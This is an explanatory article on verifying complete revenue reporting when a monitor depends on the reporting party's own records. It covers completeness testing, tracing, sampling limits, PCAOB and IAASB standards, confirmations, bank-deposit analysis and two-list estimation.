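# Verifying that all revenue is reported when the monitor depends on the reporting party's records

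## What complete revenue reporting means and why a ledger cannot prove it

Revenue verification means checking a company's or a government's statement of what it has sold. People do it when someone else's money or rights depend on the figure. For example, a patent holder collects a royalty on each product that a licensee sells, and a state may charge a levy on what a mine produces. The figure can also decide whether a seller has kept within a cap or whether a law applies to it. Whoever relies on the figure has to find out what the seller already knows. The international board that oversaw Iraq's oil fund after 2003 had this problem, and the United States government faces it again with its claim to a share of AI chip sales to China.

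A revenue report can include sales that never happened or omit sales that did. Checking each sale in the report will expose the invented ones but not the omitted ones, because they aren't there to check. Most of the difficulty of verifying that all revenue is reported comes from this.

### The monitor's position

The monitor is the independent person or body that checks the report, and the reporting party is the company or government whose revenue is in question. The monitor works mainly with what the reporting party hands over. It handles neither the money nor the goods, since buyers pay into the reporting party's accounts and the goods leave from its warehouses. It also cannot rely on the party's internal controls, which are the procedures an organisation uses to record transactions correctly and prevent fraud, such as a rule that the clerk who dispatches goods cannot also delete invoices.

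Ordinary auditors are rarely in such a weak position. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who uses information produced by a company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. A monitor who distrusts those controls must test the information directly, and testing completeness requires something outside the records to compare them with. Similar rules apply to outside documents that the company passes on in electronic form, such as bank statements. The auditor must find out how the company received and kept the file, then test either for alterations or the controls meant to prevent them. The PCAOB accordingly ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the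 auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else.

Questioning managers does not make up for what a ledger cannot prove. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), states that managers are often best placed to commit fraud and that questioning them is unlikely to tell an auditor much about their own frauds. Auditors in many countries follow the board's standards, and this one applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

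### Completeness, occurrence and the direction of a test

Auditors break the claim that a set of accounts is right into smaller claims, called assertions, and test them separately. The two that matter most here are completeness and occurrence. Completeness means that every sale that should be in the report is in it, and occurrence means that every sale in the report took place. A report can satisfy either one without the other.

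For example, a company makes 10,000 sales in a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $1 billion, and owes a 15% levy on that revenue. It reports 9,500 sales, all with real buyers and correct prices. The report meets the test of occurrence because every sale in it happened, but it fails the test of completeness because it omits 500 sales worth $50 million. The company therefore pays $142.5 million instead of $150 million, which is $7.5 million less than it owes.

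Tests for occurrence and completeness run in opposite directions. The monitor tests occurrence by vouching, which means following an entry in the accounts back to the documents behind it. An entry with no dispatch note and no payment may be invented. To test completeness, the monitor traces an original document, such as a dispatch note, forward to the accounts. If the goods left and no entry exists, a sale is missing. UWorld, which prepares candidates for the American accountancy exams, warns them that examiners sometimes write "trace" when they mean "vouch", and advises them to learn the direction of the test rather than its name.

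Tracing can only find missing entries for transactions that are in the documents it starts from. If the company in the example forgot to invoice 500 deliveries, the monitor can find them through the dispatch notes. But if the company meant to hide them, it can withhold those 500 notes too, and the monitor will trace 9,500 notes to 9,500 entries and find nothing wrong. Auditors use the term "reciprocal population" for any separate source in which a missing item would appear. Fieldguide, a vendor of audit software, counts shipping documents and later payments among such sources, but adds that the hardest omissions to detect are outside every internal system, such as an invoice left on a desk and never entered. The monitor therefore needs a narrower kind of reciprocal population, an independent list, meaning a list of transactions that the reporting party did not produce and cannot edit. Even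 that can fail if whoever keeps the list colludes with the reporting party. The IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive.

### Which way the incentive points

A company seeking investment or a loan benefits from reporting high revenue, so the frauds to expect are invented sales and sales booked too early. Auditors look for these by picking recorded sales and checking whether they happened. According to Fieldguide, most standard audit procedures developed around this direction of testing. A party that owes a percentage of its revenue benefits from reporting less. The company in the example saves $15,000 for every sale it leaves out, and an auditor who tests only for overstated revenue will give it a clean result.

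Professional standards recognise both understatement and overstatement. The IAASB's examples of fraudulent reporting include managers who understate earnings to reduce tax and managers who inflate them to secure a bank loan. Auditors must also presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud, and the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) stresses that they may set this presumption aside only in limited circumstances. But the presumption does not specify which way the figure is likely to be wrong, so auditors must judge that for each engagement. Their judgement affects which evidence is useful because, according to the PCAOB, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the procedure to look for understatement or overstatement.

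Caps and thresholds change how much a company gains by hiding a sale. Under a levy, the gain grows steadily with each hidden sale. But if a legal duty begins at annual sales of $1 billion and the company is exactly at that line, it can escape the whole duty by hiding a single sale of $100,000. An omission far too small to matter to an investor can therefore decide whether the duty applies. With a cap of $950 million, the company would record the same 9,500 entries as it did under the levy, but its motive would be to stay within the cap. Thresholds can also give companies a reason to overstate revenue, as in the IAASB's example of government aid programmes that applicants must reach a certain level to enter.

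Many reporting parties will face both pressures at once. A listed company that owes a levy on one product wants its total revenue to look large to shareholders and the revenue from that product to look small to the state. Omitting a sale entirely would also remove it from the accounts that investors read, so the company does better to record the sale but attribute the revenue to something the levy does not cover.

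### How revenue goes missing

The crudest way to hide revenue is never to record the sale. The seller delivers the goods, and the buyer pays into an account that the monitor doesn't know about. Charities can lose donations to insiders in a similar way. *Auditing Fundraising Revenue of Not-for-Profit Entities in a Digital Age* (2023), a staff bulletin from the AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter, describes diverting donations to bank accounts that the governing body does not control as a common type of fraud against not-for-profits.

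The reporting party can also keep revenue out of its ledger (its record of transactions) by booking sales in an affiliate, a company under the same ownership. If a sister company signs the contracts for 500 units and collects the $50 million, the reporting party's ledger is still accurate, because that legal entity made only the other 9,500 sales. The $50 million is missing from the report only if the duty to report covers the whole group rather than the one company.

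The party can also record the sale but assign it elsewhere. It can label 500 units as a different product or as sales to a country outside the levy, or it can move December's deliveries into January. A reader of the full accounts could still find all the money, but the report on the levied product is $50 million short. Delay is the mildest of these, because the party still pays if it reports the sale the next year. Delay matters more under an annual cap, because a sale moved to January no longer counts against the year in which it took place.

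The party can also understate the price. It reports all 10,000 sales at $95,000 each, and the buyers pay the remaining $5,000 per unit under another heading, perhaps a consulting contract with an affiliate. Again, $50 million is missing. This is hard for the monitor to detect because the number of sales is correct and the contract, invoice and bank receipt all show $95,000. Netting omits the same amount. The party charges $100,000, subtracts $5,000 for freight and commission, and reports the rest. In this case the contract still shows the full price, so a monitor who reads it will see the deduction.

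In these last two cases the report lists every sale but understates the revenue. Auditors would classify this as a problem of valuation, or whether amounts are right, which the PCAOB treats as a separate assertion from completeness. A monitor checking that all revenue is reported has to cover both, because a method that only counts units will miss a falsified price.

The fraud standard covers some of these methods better than others. The IAASB lists omitting transactions or delaying their recording, misusing accounting rules on amounts and classification, and altering a transaction's terms. It also notes that dealings with related parties can offer opportunities for collusion. These descriptions don't show how often any of the methods occurs.

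### Omission and honest disagreement

A $50 million gap can involve no concealment. The revenue base is the quantity from which the parties calculate a payment, or against which they measure a cap or a legal threshold, such as gross sales of one product in one country. Such definitions leave room for argument. A contract may base a payment on "sales" without stating whether freight and refunds are deducted first. A buyer may have its billing address in one country and use the goods in another. A seller may ship in December and receive the money in February. If the company in the example deducts $5,000 of freight per unit because it reads the contract that way, it reports the same figure as a company that makes the deduction dishonestly.

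An honest disagreement differs from an omission mostly in disclosure. A party that honestly disagrees shows the monitor all 10,000 sales and the rule it applied, so the two sides can argue, in court if necessary, about an amount they both know. If the party omits sales, the monitor doesn't know there is anything to argue about. Another sign of honesty is that the party sticks to its rule even when the rule costs it money. An IAASB standard lists as a warning sign management estimates that repeatedly fall at the favourable end of the possible range. But according to the same standard, auditors find it difficult to tell fraud from error in areas that call for judgement, and a monitor with less access is unlikely to do better.

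The parties have to agree on the revenue base, meaning which sales belong in the report, before anyone can test whether the report is complete. A monitor should also keep disputed amounts separate from unexplained ones, because readers can't tell from a combined total whether the parties disagree over freight charges or one of them has left out sales from a hidden warehouse.

### Why sampling the ledger finds nothing

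Now suppose the monitor draws 300 of the 9,500 reported sales at random and checks each one against its contract, dispatch note and payment, and all 300 match. If 1% of the reported entries were false, a sample of 300 would contain no false entries only about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049), so the monitor can be about 95% confident that false entries make up less than 1% of the list. But the sample could not include any of the 500 missing sales, because it was drawn only from the reported ones.

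A larger sample does not help the monitor find omitted sales. Even if the monitor vouches all 9,500 entries, which removes the doubt about false entries, it will find no missing sales. Because omitted sales are not in the ledger, the chance of drawing any particular set of 300 entries is the same whether 0, 500 or 5,000 sales were omitted. The sample therefore provides no evidence about how many sales are missing.

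*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, states that an auditor cannot detect understatement from omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes the omitted items. The standard distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else, including the choice of a procedure that does not suit the purpose. Sampling risk shrinks as the sample grows, but nonsampling risk can remain even if the auditor checks every item. The wording that applies until 15 December 2026 gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in the ledger, and says their answers cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the ledger leaves out. The standard also tells auditors to project a sample's errors onto the items from which they drew the sample, so here the projection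 covers only the 9,500 recorded items, not all 10,000.

With a full list of the 10,000 dispatches, the monitor could detect missing entries using the same sample size and effort. If it drew 300 dispatches and traced each to the ledger, it should expect about 15 to have no entry, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million.

Auditors still get this wrong in practice. In December 2023, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) published a list of common failings from its reviews of audit work. Some auditors had picked their sales samples from ledger reports. Others had only checked that invoice numbers ran in sequence, "effectively confirming that the accounting system can count". If the company in the example never issues the 500 invoices, its numbers still run from 1 to 9,500 without a gap. Other auditors had judged an item low-risk because its recorded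 value was small, although a small recorded value may itself result from understatement. Fieldguide, which sells AI tools for this work, acknowledges that using software to scan more of the wrong source only repeats the mistake on a larger scale.

When auditors can find no outside source, they usually say so. Charities that collect cash are a familiar example, because nobody records a donation before it reaches the collecting tin. The AUASB allows an auditor to qualify the opinion by excluding cash donations from it where the charity cannot practicably establish controls over collection and the evidence is therefore insufficient. In the model wording in *Audit Qualifications*, an article by the New Zealand arm of the accountancy network RSM, the auditor states that there were "no practical procedures available to us to confirm the completeness of this revenue". The article also raises a difficulty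 that every monitor shares. Auditors normally judge whether an error is large enough to matter, but they cannot easily judge this for a missing amount they have no means of estimating.

RSM sensibly objects to auditors who qualify all of a charity's income when only part of it is uncertain, since they could easily verify a government grant. A monitor can likewise state, for each revenue stream, what it was able to check. But RSM considers such a qualification generally no problem for a charity, whose records are weak mostly because it relies on volunteers and has a small budget. The company in the example profits from its weak records and would still keep the $7.5 million after a qualified opinion.

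## Testing the party's records against one another

Most companies record a sale more than once. An order and a dispatch note usually precede the invoice, and a commission payment or a warranty registration may follow it. Someone who leaves the sale out of the ledger may overlook some of these records or lack the access to change them, so a monitor can search for the ones that remain.

A monitor can start with these tests because they need nothing from outsiders. They work best against carelessness and concealment known to only part of the organisation. If the people hiding the sales control every system, they can make all the records agree.

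### Tracing deliveries to the ledger

For tracing, the monitor needs a file of every source document from the period and must decide which kind to start with. ACCA suggests that auditors who have been sampling from ledger reports start with sales orders or till rolls instead. Orders are placed before anything is shipped or billed, so they can reveal a sale with no dispatch note. But the file also includes cancelled orders, which the monitor must separate from hidden sales. A dispatch note is better evidence of a sale because it shows that goods left the building, and a delivery log signed by the customer is better still.

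The monitor looks up the ledger entry for each document and compares the customer, product, quantity, date and price. Matching by document number alone would miss a sale that the party entered under a product outside the levy. The monitor also has to cross off each entry after matching it, or two deliveries to the same customer could both match a single invoice.

Sometimes the party cannot produce a document the monitor selected. The PCAOB tells auditors in this position to ask whether treating the item as wrong would change their conclusion. If it would, they should look for other evidence. They should also consider whether the reason the document is missing suggests fraud or casts doubt on the managers' integrity. A monitor who already distrusts the party can reasonably be stricter and count a missing document as an unreported sale until the party shows otherwise. If the party keeps no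 dispatch notes, ACCA suggests working from stock movements or purchase records.

Suppose the monitor in the example traces 300 dispatch notes and finds that 15 have no entry. Projecting that 5% onto all 10,000 dispatches gives 500 missing sales, or $50 million. The estimate is rough, because this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%, or $30 million to $80 million. The monitor should also check whether the 15 have anything in common. If all of those shipments left from one warehouse, checking everything that warehouse shipped makes more sense than enlarging the sample.

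Where both records are electronic, software can match all 10,000 dispatches to the ledger, so the monitor may not need a sample. But if the party wrote both files itself, a perfect match may only mean that it edited both. The PCAOB discussed this kind of matching in proposed rules that its overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). Some commenters had asked whether it was enough for auditors to match every quantity invoiced to every quantity shipped and find no exceptions. The board declined to give a general answer, but said that auditors may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

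### How many documents to trace

Suppose a share *p* of the dispatches has no ledger entry, and the monitor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of having an entry, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing sale is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of dispatched sales are missing and the monitor traces 60 notes, the chance of finding at least one missing sale is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The number of notes needed for that level of confidence is roughly 3 divided by *p*, the share of sales missing, so it rises quickly as omissions get rarer. At 1% the monitor needs about 300 notes. At 0.1% the formula gives about 3,000, but about 2,600 would be enough here because the monitor is drawing from only 10,000 notes and doesn't pick the same one twice.

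If the monitor traces 300 notes and finds all of them in the ledger, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of sales missing from it, because (1 − *p*)^300 falls to 0.05 when *p* is 0.99%. For this company, 1% is 100 sales, worth $10 million in revenue and $1.5 million in levy. The monitor has found no missing sales, but it can't rule out omissions up to that size.

For a legal threshold, 1% may be far too loose. If the company escapes a duty by hiding one sale, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that sale. The monitor would have to trace 9,500 of the 10,000 notes to have a 95% chance of finding it, so in practice it has to trace them all.

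The bound also applies only to the number of sales, not their value. Suppose the party omitted only ten dispatches, each worth $10 million. A random sample of 300 dispatches would have only about a 26% chance of including any of them, even though $100 million was missing. To address this, the PCAOB calls for auditors to examine every item that is too large to leave to chance and to split the rest into groups of similar items before sampling.

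A monitor should be careful about adopting an auditor's tolerances. The PCAOB accepts that auditors testing a control, such as a required approval, might tolerate departures in 5% or even 10% of cases. That is reasonable for approvals, since a payment can be correct even if nobody signed for it. But a dispatch note with no ledger entry may be a missing sale, and 5% of this company's revenue is $50 million. The PCAOB also expects larger samples from auditors who can't rely on controls or other tests, and a monitor usually can't rely on either.

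These figures assume that the omitted sales left dispatch notes. If the party destroyed the notes for all 500, the 1% bound would cover only the remaining 9,500 notes.

Partial destruction is harder to recognise. Suppose the party removes 400 of the 500 notes and overlooks the other 100. The file now holds 9,600 notes, about 1% of them with no ledger entry, and a sample of 60 has only a 47% chance of including at least one of these. A sample of 300 will probably contain about three, but the monitor would then estimate around 100 missing sales when there are really 500. The monitor should therefore treat even a few unexplained notes as a reason to check whether others have been removed.

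### Gaps in numbering and sales near the period end

If the party removes documents from a numbered series, the removal leaves gaps. If it never invoices a sale, the invoice series has no gap, so checking for gaps is more useful on documents that are numbered before anyone has decided to hide the sale. For example, if software numbers each order on arrival, deleting 500 orders later leaves 500 missing numbers.

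Gaps can also have innocent causes. Staff cancel orders, and some software reserves a block of numbers and doesn't use them all. The monitor should ask for evidence of each cancellation and compare the rate of gaps between months and warehouses. A party that expects the test can renumber its documents or keep a second series for the hidden sales. To detect renumbering, the monitor can visit during the year and write down the latest number in use. If the last dispatch note on 30 June was number 5,010, the file the party hands over in January should show 5,010 as the last number for 30 June.

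Auditors use cutoff tests around the end of a period to find sales that the party has recorded in the wrong period. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019), which represents the auditors of US public companies, describes the usual method, in which auditors test sales for a sufficient period before and after the year-end and obtain evidence of when delivery took place. For a December year-end, the monitor can trace December's dispatch notes to the ledger to check that the sales are dated in December, then vouch January's entries back to their dispatch dates. Vouching helps here because a delayed sale is in the ledger, but in the wrong year. The monitor needs the right to see the next period's ledger and has to wait until it exists.

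A short delay can be enough to stay within a revenue cap. The company in the example makes about 27 sales a day, so it can lower its annual revenue from $1 billion to the $950 million cap by delaying the last 18 days of sales until the next year. If its sales are steady, this works only once. The 500 sales delayed from the first year count toward the second, so the second year's total is 10,000 again even if the company delays another 500.

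A credit note cancels all or part of an invoice, usually because the customer has returned the goods. ACCA wants auditors to look for credit notes issued after the year-end, since these may show that the reported revenue was too high. A party that owes a levy has a motive to understate its revenue instead, and may issue false credit notes against real sales. The monitor should match each credit note to a return or a refund.

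### Comparing systems kept for different purposes

The finance department may control both the ledger and the dispatch file, but other departments keep records for other reasons. Sales staff want commission on every deal, so a commission file may list a sale that the ledger omits. Customers register products for warranty cover and contact support when something breaks, whether or not the seller booked the sale properly. For services, a delivery log may show a customer using an account that was never billed. To keep a sale out of these systems, the party has to pay the salesperson some other way and persuade the customer to do without normal support.

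The monitor matches records across the systems by serial number where there is one, and otherwise by customer and date. Suppose customers registered 2,000 units for warranty and the monitor finds only 1,900 of them in the ledger. This again suggests that 5% of sales are missing, but the true share of all 10,000 is likely to be higher. Buyers of hidden units probably register less often than everyone else, because the party has good reason to handle their repairs separately. Some of the 100 unmatched units may have an innocent explanation, such as a free replacement or a demonstration model, so the monitor has to check them before counting them as missing sales.

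Agreement between two systems is weak evidence if one of them feeds the other. Many companies calculate commissions from issued invoices, so a sale with no invoice will have no commission either. ACCA found auditors mistakenly relying on a reconciliation of sales to VAT returns to confirm that income was complete. If a company prepares its VAT return from the sales ledger, any sale missing from the ledger will also be missing from the return. Before relying on a comparison, the monitor should find out which system creates each record first and how the record reaches the other system. When a company runs everything from one database, its reports may all come from the same source.

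### Getting the data

A test can fail if the party chooses what data the monitor receives. For example, whoever exports the dispatch file can leave out a warehouse by setting one filter, and the spreadsheet will still look normal. According to the SEC notice, PCAOB inspections found that some auditors had not properly evaluated the reliability of information from the company, and the PCAOB's investor advisers worried that auditors relied on such information too much.

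The monitor should run the export itself on the live system, or watch while someone else does. It needs to see the filters for dates, legal entities, warehouses and record status, because systems often hide deleted or draft records by default. Watching can also reveal things the monitor didn't know to ask for. ACCA suggests that auditors who can't get a letter from the bank watch the client log in to online banking, in case an unfamiliar account appears.

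Next, the monitor compares the file with the system. It notes the number of records shown on the screen and a control total (the sum of one field, such as quantity or price), then recalculates both from the file. If the system shows 10,000 dispatches and the file has 9,500, the export has dropped 500. If the figures agree, the monitor knows only that the file is a faithful copy of the system, which may itself be missing sales.

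The monitor then stores a copy where the party can't reach it. It can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the contents do. By comparing the stored copy with a second export some months later, the monitor can see which records have appeared or disappeared.

The monitor should get a copy of the ledger, and the system logs that show who created, changed or deleted each entry, before it announces which deliveries it will trace. Otherwise the party can look up the 300 selected deliveries, find the 15 with no invoice, and enter those sales before the monitor checks. The monitor would then find nothing wrong, although 485 sales would still be missing. If it has the earlier copy, it will see that the 15 entries are new. The logs can also show this, but an administrator with enough access may be able to edit them, and they won't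 include a sale that staff record only in a private spreadsheet.

### The US rule on outside documents that the company supplies

Some of the party's files came from others, such as customers' purchase orders, carriers' shipping records and banks' lists of receipts, but the party may have changed them. To address this risk for electronic files, the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to *AS 1105*, which requires auditors to understand how the company handled a file and then test either the file or the controls over it. The paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

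To test whether a company has changed a file it received from an outside source, the auditor compares the file with the original or with a copy obtained directly from the source. In the PCAOB's examples, reformatting a date from European to American style may be harmless, but deleting records or changing a customer's details, an amount or a quantity can make the file unreliable.

The auditing profession objected mainly to the testing requirement. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024) summarises letters from KPMG, PwC, EY, RSM's American firm and the CAQ. These groups feared that auditors would have to test every piece of outside information, however low the risk, or else test controls that some companies didn't have. They added that many companies hold no paper originals to compare the information with. PwC said it could not support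 the amendments without changes or guidance. The CAQ argued in its *Comment Letter to the SEC re Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* (2024) that the board seemed to presume an equal risk of modification for all such information. It also thought the requirement conflicted with another paragraph of the same standard, under which auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents.

The SEC considered most of these concerns misplaced and approved the rule in August 2024. It said auditors could still adjust their work to the risk, treat an electronic file as the original, and show that information was reliable without testing controls. It also encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance. The PCAOB had published none eleven months later, when the CAQ (2025) asked for a one-year delay in a letter that quoted SEC commissioner Hester Peirce's warning that the standard "could be very expensive".

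The board kept the date but relaxed how it would enforce the rule. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued that September, an auditor may not need separate testing if there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone at the company has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. "Remote" has its usual US accounting meaning of a slight chance. To reach that conclusion, the auditor considers the risk of misstatement, how important the information is to the audit, and the results of other procedures. The auditor must still understand the source of the information and the company's process.

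The CAQ welcomed the staff guidance that followed in October. By November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page listed no project to amend the paragraph, although the board was considering changes to its fraud standard. The first calendar-year audits under the rule cover 2026. Auditors will finish most of them in 2027, so it is too early to know how much they will use the relief.

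### Whether a distrustful monitor can use the relief

A monitor that distrusts the party can't use this relief, because it can't reasonably conclude that the chance of harmful changes is remote. The first case in the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) illustrates the low-risk conditions the relief requires. An auditor is checking a large number of small operating expenses against invoices from unrelated vendors. The risk is low, no single invoice matters much, and the company stores the files exactly as they arrive. When a monitor checks for hidden sales, by contrast, the party saves money by changing the files, a single shipping file may be the main evidence, and the monitor has only the party's word for how it handled that file.

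In the second case, which is closer to the monitor's work, the PCAOB's staff do require testing. The company receives its list of customer payments through an automatic feed from the bank, then converts the list to store it in its own accounting system. The auditor rates the risk as moderate and has identified no risk of fraud. If the list needs testing even then, a monitor who suspects fraud cannot justify skipping the test.

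The staff offer the auditor two ways to check the company's list of payments. The auditor can test the company's controls, but this is little use to a monitor who has already decided not to rely on them. The auditor can also compare a selection of payments in the list with the company's bank statements. The company downloads those statements itself, though, and the example assumes that the auditor has already found them reliable, so the monitor would need to get them directly from the bank.

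The monitor would also need to reverse the comparison. The auditor in the example is testing whether the listed payments occurred, so it makes sense to start from the company's list and look for each payment on the bank statement. To find payments that the company has deleted from the list, the monitor has to start from the bank statement and look for each receipt on the list.

The policy statement is also only a commitment about how the PCAOB will inspect and discipline audit firms. It doesn't make any document more reliable, and it doesn't protect a monitor that works under a contract or statute rather than the board's standards. A monitor that plans to rely on the company's audited accounts should ask whether the auditors used the relief for any sales documents. Even if the auditors tested every file, they tested only whether the company had altered the files it handed over, so the monitor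 would have to learn of a withheld purchase order from the customer.

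## Matching reports with banks, buyers and customs

A seller can delete its own record of a sale, but the buyer still has a purchase invoice and the buyer's bank still has a record of the payment. If the goods crossed a border, a customs office may also have a declaration. A monitor can use these outside records to find sales that the seller has removed from every system it controls. To do so, the monitor has to get the records without going through the seller and decide whom to ask without relying on the seller's list of customers.

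### Keeping control of the question and the answer

A confirmation is a written enquiry that an auditor sends directly to an outsider, such as a letter asking a customer how much it owed the company on 31 December. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules for confirmations. The board adopted it in September 2023 to replace an older standard, and it applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. In the Federal Register (2023), the board justified the change by citing continuing inspection findings and enforcement cases, some of them against auditors who had lost control of the confirmation process.

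Under the new standard, the auditor has to select the items to confirm, send the requests directly to the outside party and receive the answers directly. The company's internal auditors may not do any of this. If the company chose the customers, it could steer the auditor towards friendly ones. If it sent the letters, it could change the figures or address the letters to an accomplice. If the replies came back through its finance department, someone there could rewrite them.

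The PCAOB also lists signs that someone has intercepted a reply, such as an unfamiliar email address or a missing signature. If a customer replies to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the customer to resend the reply to the auditor. The auditor must treat an oral reply as no reply. Many auditors send confirmations through an electronic platform. The standard permits this unless the company could override the platform's controls, for instance because it owns a stake in the platform.

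A monitor can send customers a form that states a figure and asks whether they agree, or a blank form on which they fill in the figure. The PCAOB considers blank forms potentially more reliable but warns that fewer people return them, because they take more work. The weakest kind of request asks customers to reply only if they disagree. The PCAOB does not accept this as sufficient evidence by itself, since a customer who doesn't reply may agree or may never have opened the letter. A monitor looking for hidden sales should use blank forms, because a form that states the party's figure shows a cooperative buyer what to confirm.

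### Why the party's customer list is the wrong place to start

Confirming sales only with customers on the party's list has the same flaw as sampling its ledger. If the company in the example made its 500 hidden sales to 20 customers who are not on the list, every customer the monitor writes to could confirm the ledger, and the monitor would still not find those sales.

Confirmations can still find some omissions. If half of the hidden sales had gone to customers on the list, asking those customers to list all their purchases during the year on a blank form could reveal those 250. Asking only what they owed at the year-end probably would not, because a customer who had already paid for a hidden delivery could truthfully answer that it owed nothing. The monitor should therefore ask each customer what it bought during the year, how much it paid, whom it paid, and into which account.

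The PCAOB's examples reflect this limit. Its example for confirming occurrence is revenue, while its examples for confirming completeness are debts and unpaid bills. A supplier who is asked what a company owes can mention a bill that the company left out of its accounts. The monitor can similarly ask buyers what they bought from the seller, because those purchases are the seller's revenue, but it has to find the buyers first.

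The standard's compulsory part doesn't help with this. It requires auditors to seek direct outside evidence for cash and accounts receivable (the amounts customers owe), but auditors usually use the company's records to choose which items to check. If experience suggests that customers won't reply about receivables, the auditor may instead use outside documents supplied by the company, which a distrustful monitor can't rely on.

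### Where an independent list can come from

A monitor appointed by contract usually cannot compel banks, buyers or customs to disclose records, so it needs either the reporting party's consent or help from an authority that can compel disclosure. The monitor should get written consent at the start for every company in the group, and the contract should treat a later withdrawal as a breach. Otherwise the party can refuse when the monitor needs the information.

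Banks have the widest coverage, since most large buyers pay by transfer. Banks owe their customers confidentiality, so a monitor needs the account holder's signed authorisation, while a tax authority or court can often demand the records. The PCAOB also accepts direct access to the bank's system in place of a confirmation letter. This works well for a monitor if the bank sets up the access and the reporting party cannot limit which accounts appear. Bank statements show who paid and how much, but rarely what the payment was for.

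Card processors hold a similar list for shops and online sellers. In the United States they must report each merchant's gross card receipts to the tax authority, so a total already exists, but a monitor needs the merchant's consent or a legal power to see it. The total leaves out cash, bank transfers and any card sales the merchant routes through a terminal registered to another company.

Customs records identify goods, quantities, values and trading partners, but the seller or its agent normally files the export declaration, and a party that hides a sale from its ledger may also misdescribe the shipment. The import declaration in the destination country is better evidence because the buyer's side usually files it. Customs offices generally keep individual declarations confidential, so the monitor may need a statute or an agreement between governments to see them. Commercial trade databases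 are easier to access and can help the monitor find names, including those of importers of Nvidia's chips, but their coverage varies by country.

The party can authorise the carriers it hires to release their delivery records, but these will omit buyers who collect goods in their own trucks. Tax authorities may hold more useful records, because buyers in some countries name their suppliers when they claim back value added tax (VAT). These claims are independent of the seller, unlike its own VAT return. Tax secrecy laws protect them, so a government monitor will find them easier to get than a private monitor will.

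Finally, the monitor can ask large buyers about their purchases. If only a few firms in the world can afford a product, the monitor can write to all of them, whether or not they are on the customer list. The reporting party can be required to include a clause in its sales contracts that obliges buyers to answer. But a hidden sale may not have this clause, so an unlisted buyer may be free to ignore the letter. Sales to public bodies are easier to check because many of them publish their contracts.

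### Adding up the bank deposits

Even without a list of buyers, a monitor can estimate total revenue from deposits in the party's bank accounts. Tax investigators use this bank-deposit method when they cannot trust a business's books. They add up all deposits, subtract those that did not come from sales, and add sales receipts that the business spent without depositing.

In the example, the company's known accounts took in $1,040 million during the year. Of this, $60 million was loans and $30 million was transfers between the company's own accounts. The company also spent $50 million of its receipts without depositing them. The implied revenue is:

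$1,040m − $60m − $30m + $50m = $1,000m

The company reported $950 million, so $50 million is missing. The shortfall appears only after the last adjustment. Deposits less loans and transfers come to exactly $950 million, so a monitor that looked only at the bank statements would have accepted the report.

The monitor looks for receipts that never reached the bank by comparing the party's spending with its withdrawals. If suppliers and staff received $700 million during the year but only $650 million left the known accounts to pay them, the other $50 million came from somewhere else. It may have been cash from customers, or it may have come from a lender, an affiliate or a bank account the monitor doesn't know about. The monitor has to find the source before calling it revenue.

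The monitor should check the deductions just as carefully, because the party can disguise sales as something else. If the party labels $50 million of customer payments as a loan from a sister company, the monitor will subtract them. The monitor should confirm each loan with the lender and check that the money came from the lender's account. For an internal transfer, it should find the matching withdrawal. If $30 million came in as transfers but only $25 million left the other known accounts, the remaining $5 million probably came from an account the party has not disclosed.

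Undisclosed accounts are the method's main weakness. If the buyers of the 500 hidden units paid into a foreign account and the party left the money there, the deposits and spending visible to the monitor would look normal, and the total would match the reported $950 million. The monitor can ask banks to list every account under the party's tax number, including accounts closed during the year. Some governments keep central registers of bank accounts, but usually only authorities may search them. Buyers can also state which account they paid into. Even after these checks, the monitor can't be sure it has found every account, and a search under the party's name will miss an account held by an affiliate or a manager's relative.

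The example also leaves out ordinary differences between money received and sales made. If customers owed the company $20 million more at the end of the year than at the start, its sales were $1,020 million, although it received only $1,000 million. The monitor also has to subtract sales taxes that the company collected for the state and add back any fees that card processors deducted before paying out. This calculation gives a total for the whole business, so if the levy covers only one product, the monitor still needs invoices or buyers' answers to decide which receipts come from that product.

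### Estimating the total from two lists

An outside list rarely covers every sale, but a partial list can still help the monitor estimate how many are missing. Suppose the ledger contains 9,500 sales and a customs list contains 2,000. The monitor matches them by serial number and finds 1,900 sales that are on both. The ledger therefore includes 95% of the sales on the customs list. If it also includes 95% of all other sales, the total is:

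9,500 × 2,000 / 1,900 = 10,000

Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The customs list includes 100 sales that are absent from the ledger, so there were at least 9,600 sales in total. The monitor has only inferred the other 400 missing sales. With lists of this size, chance alone would typically put the estimate between about 9,900 and 10,100 total sales, or 400 to 600 missing from the ledger. That range is valid only if the ledger omits the same share of sales on and off the customs list and the monitor has matched the two lists correctly.

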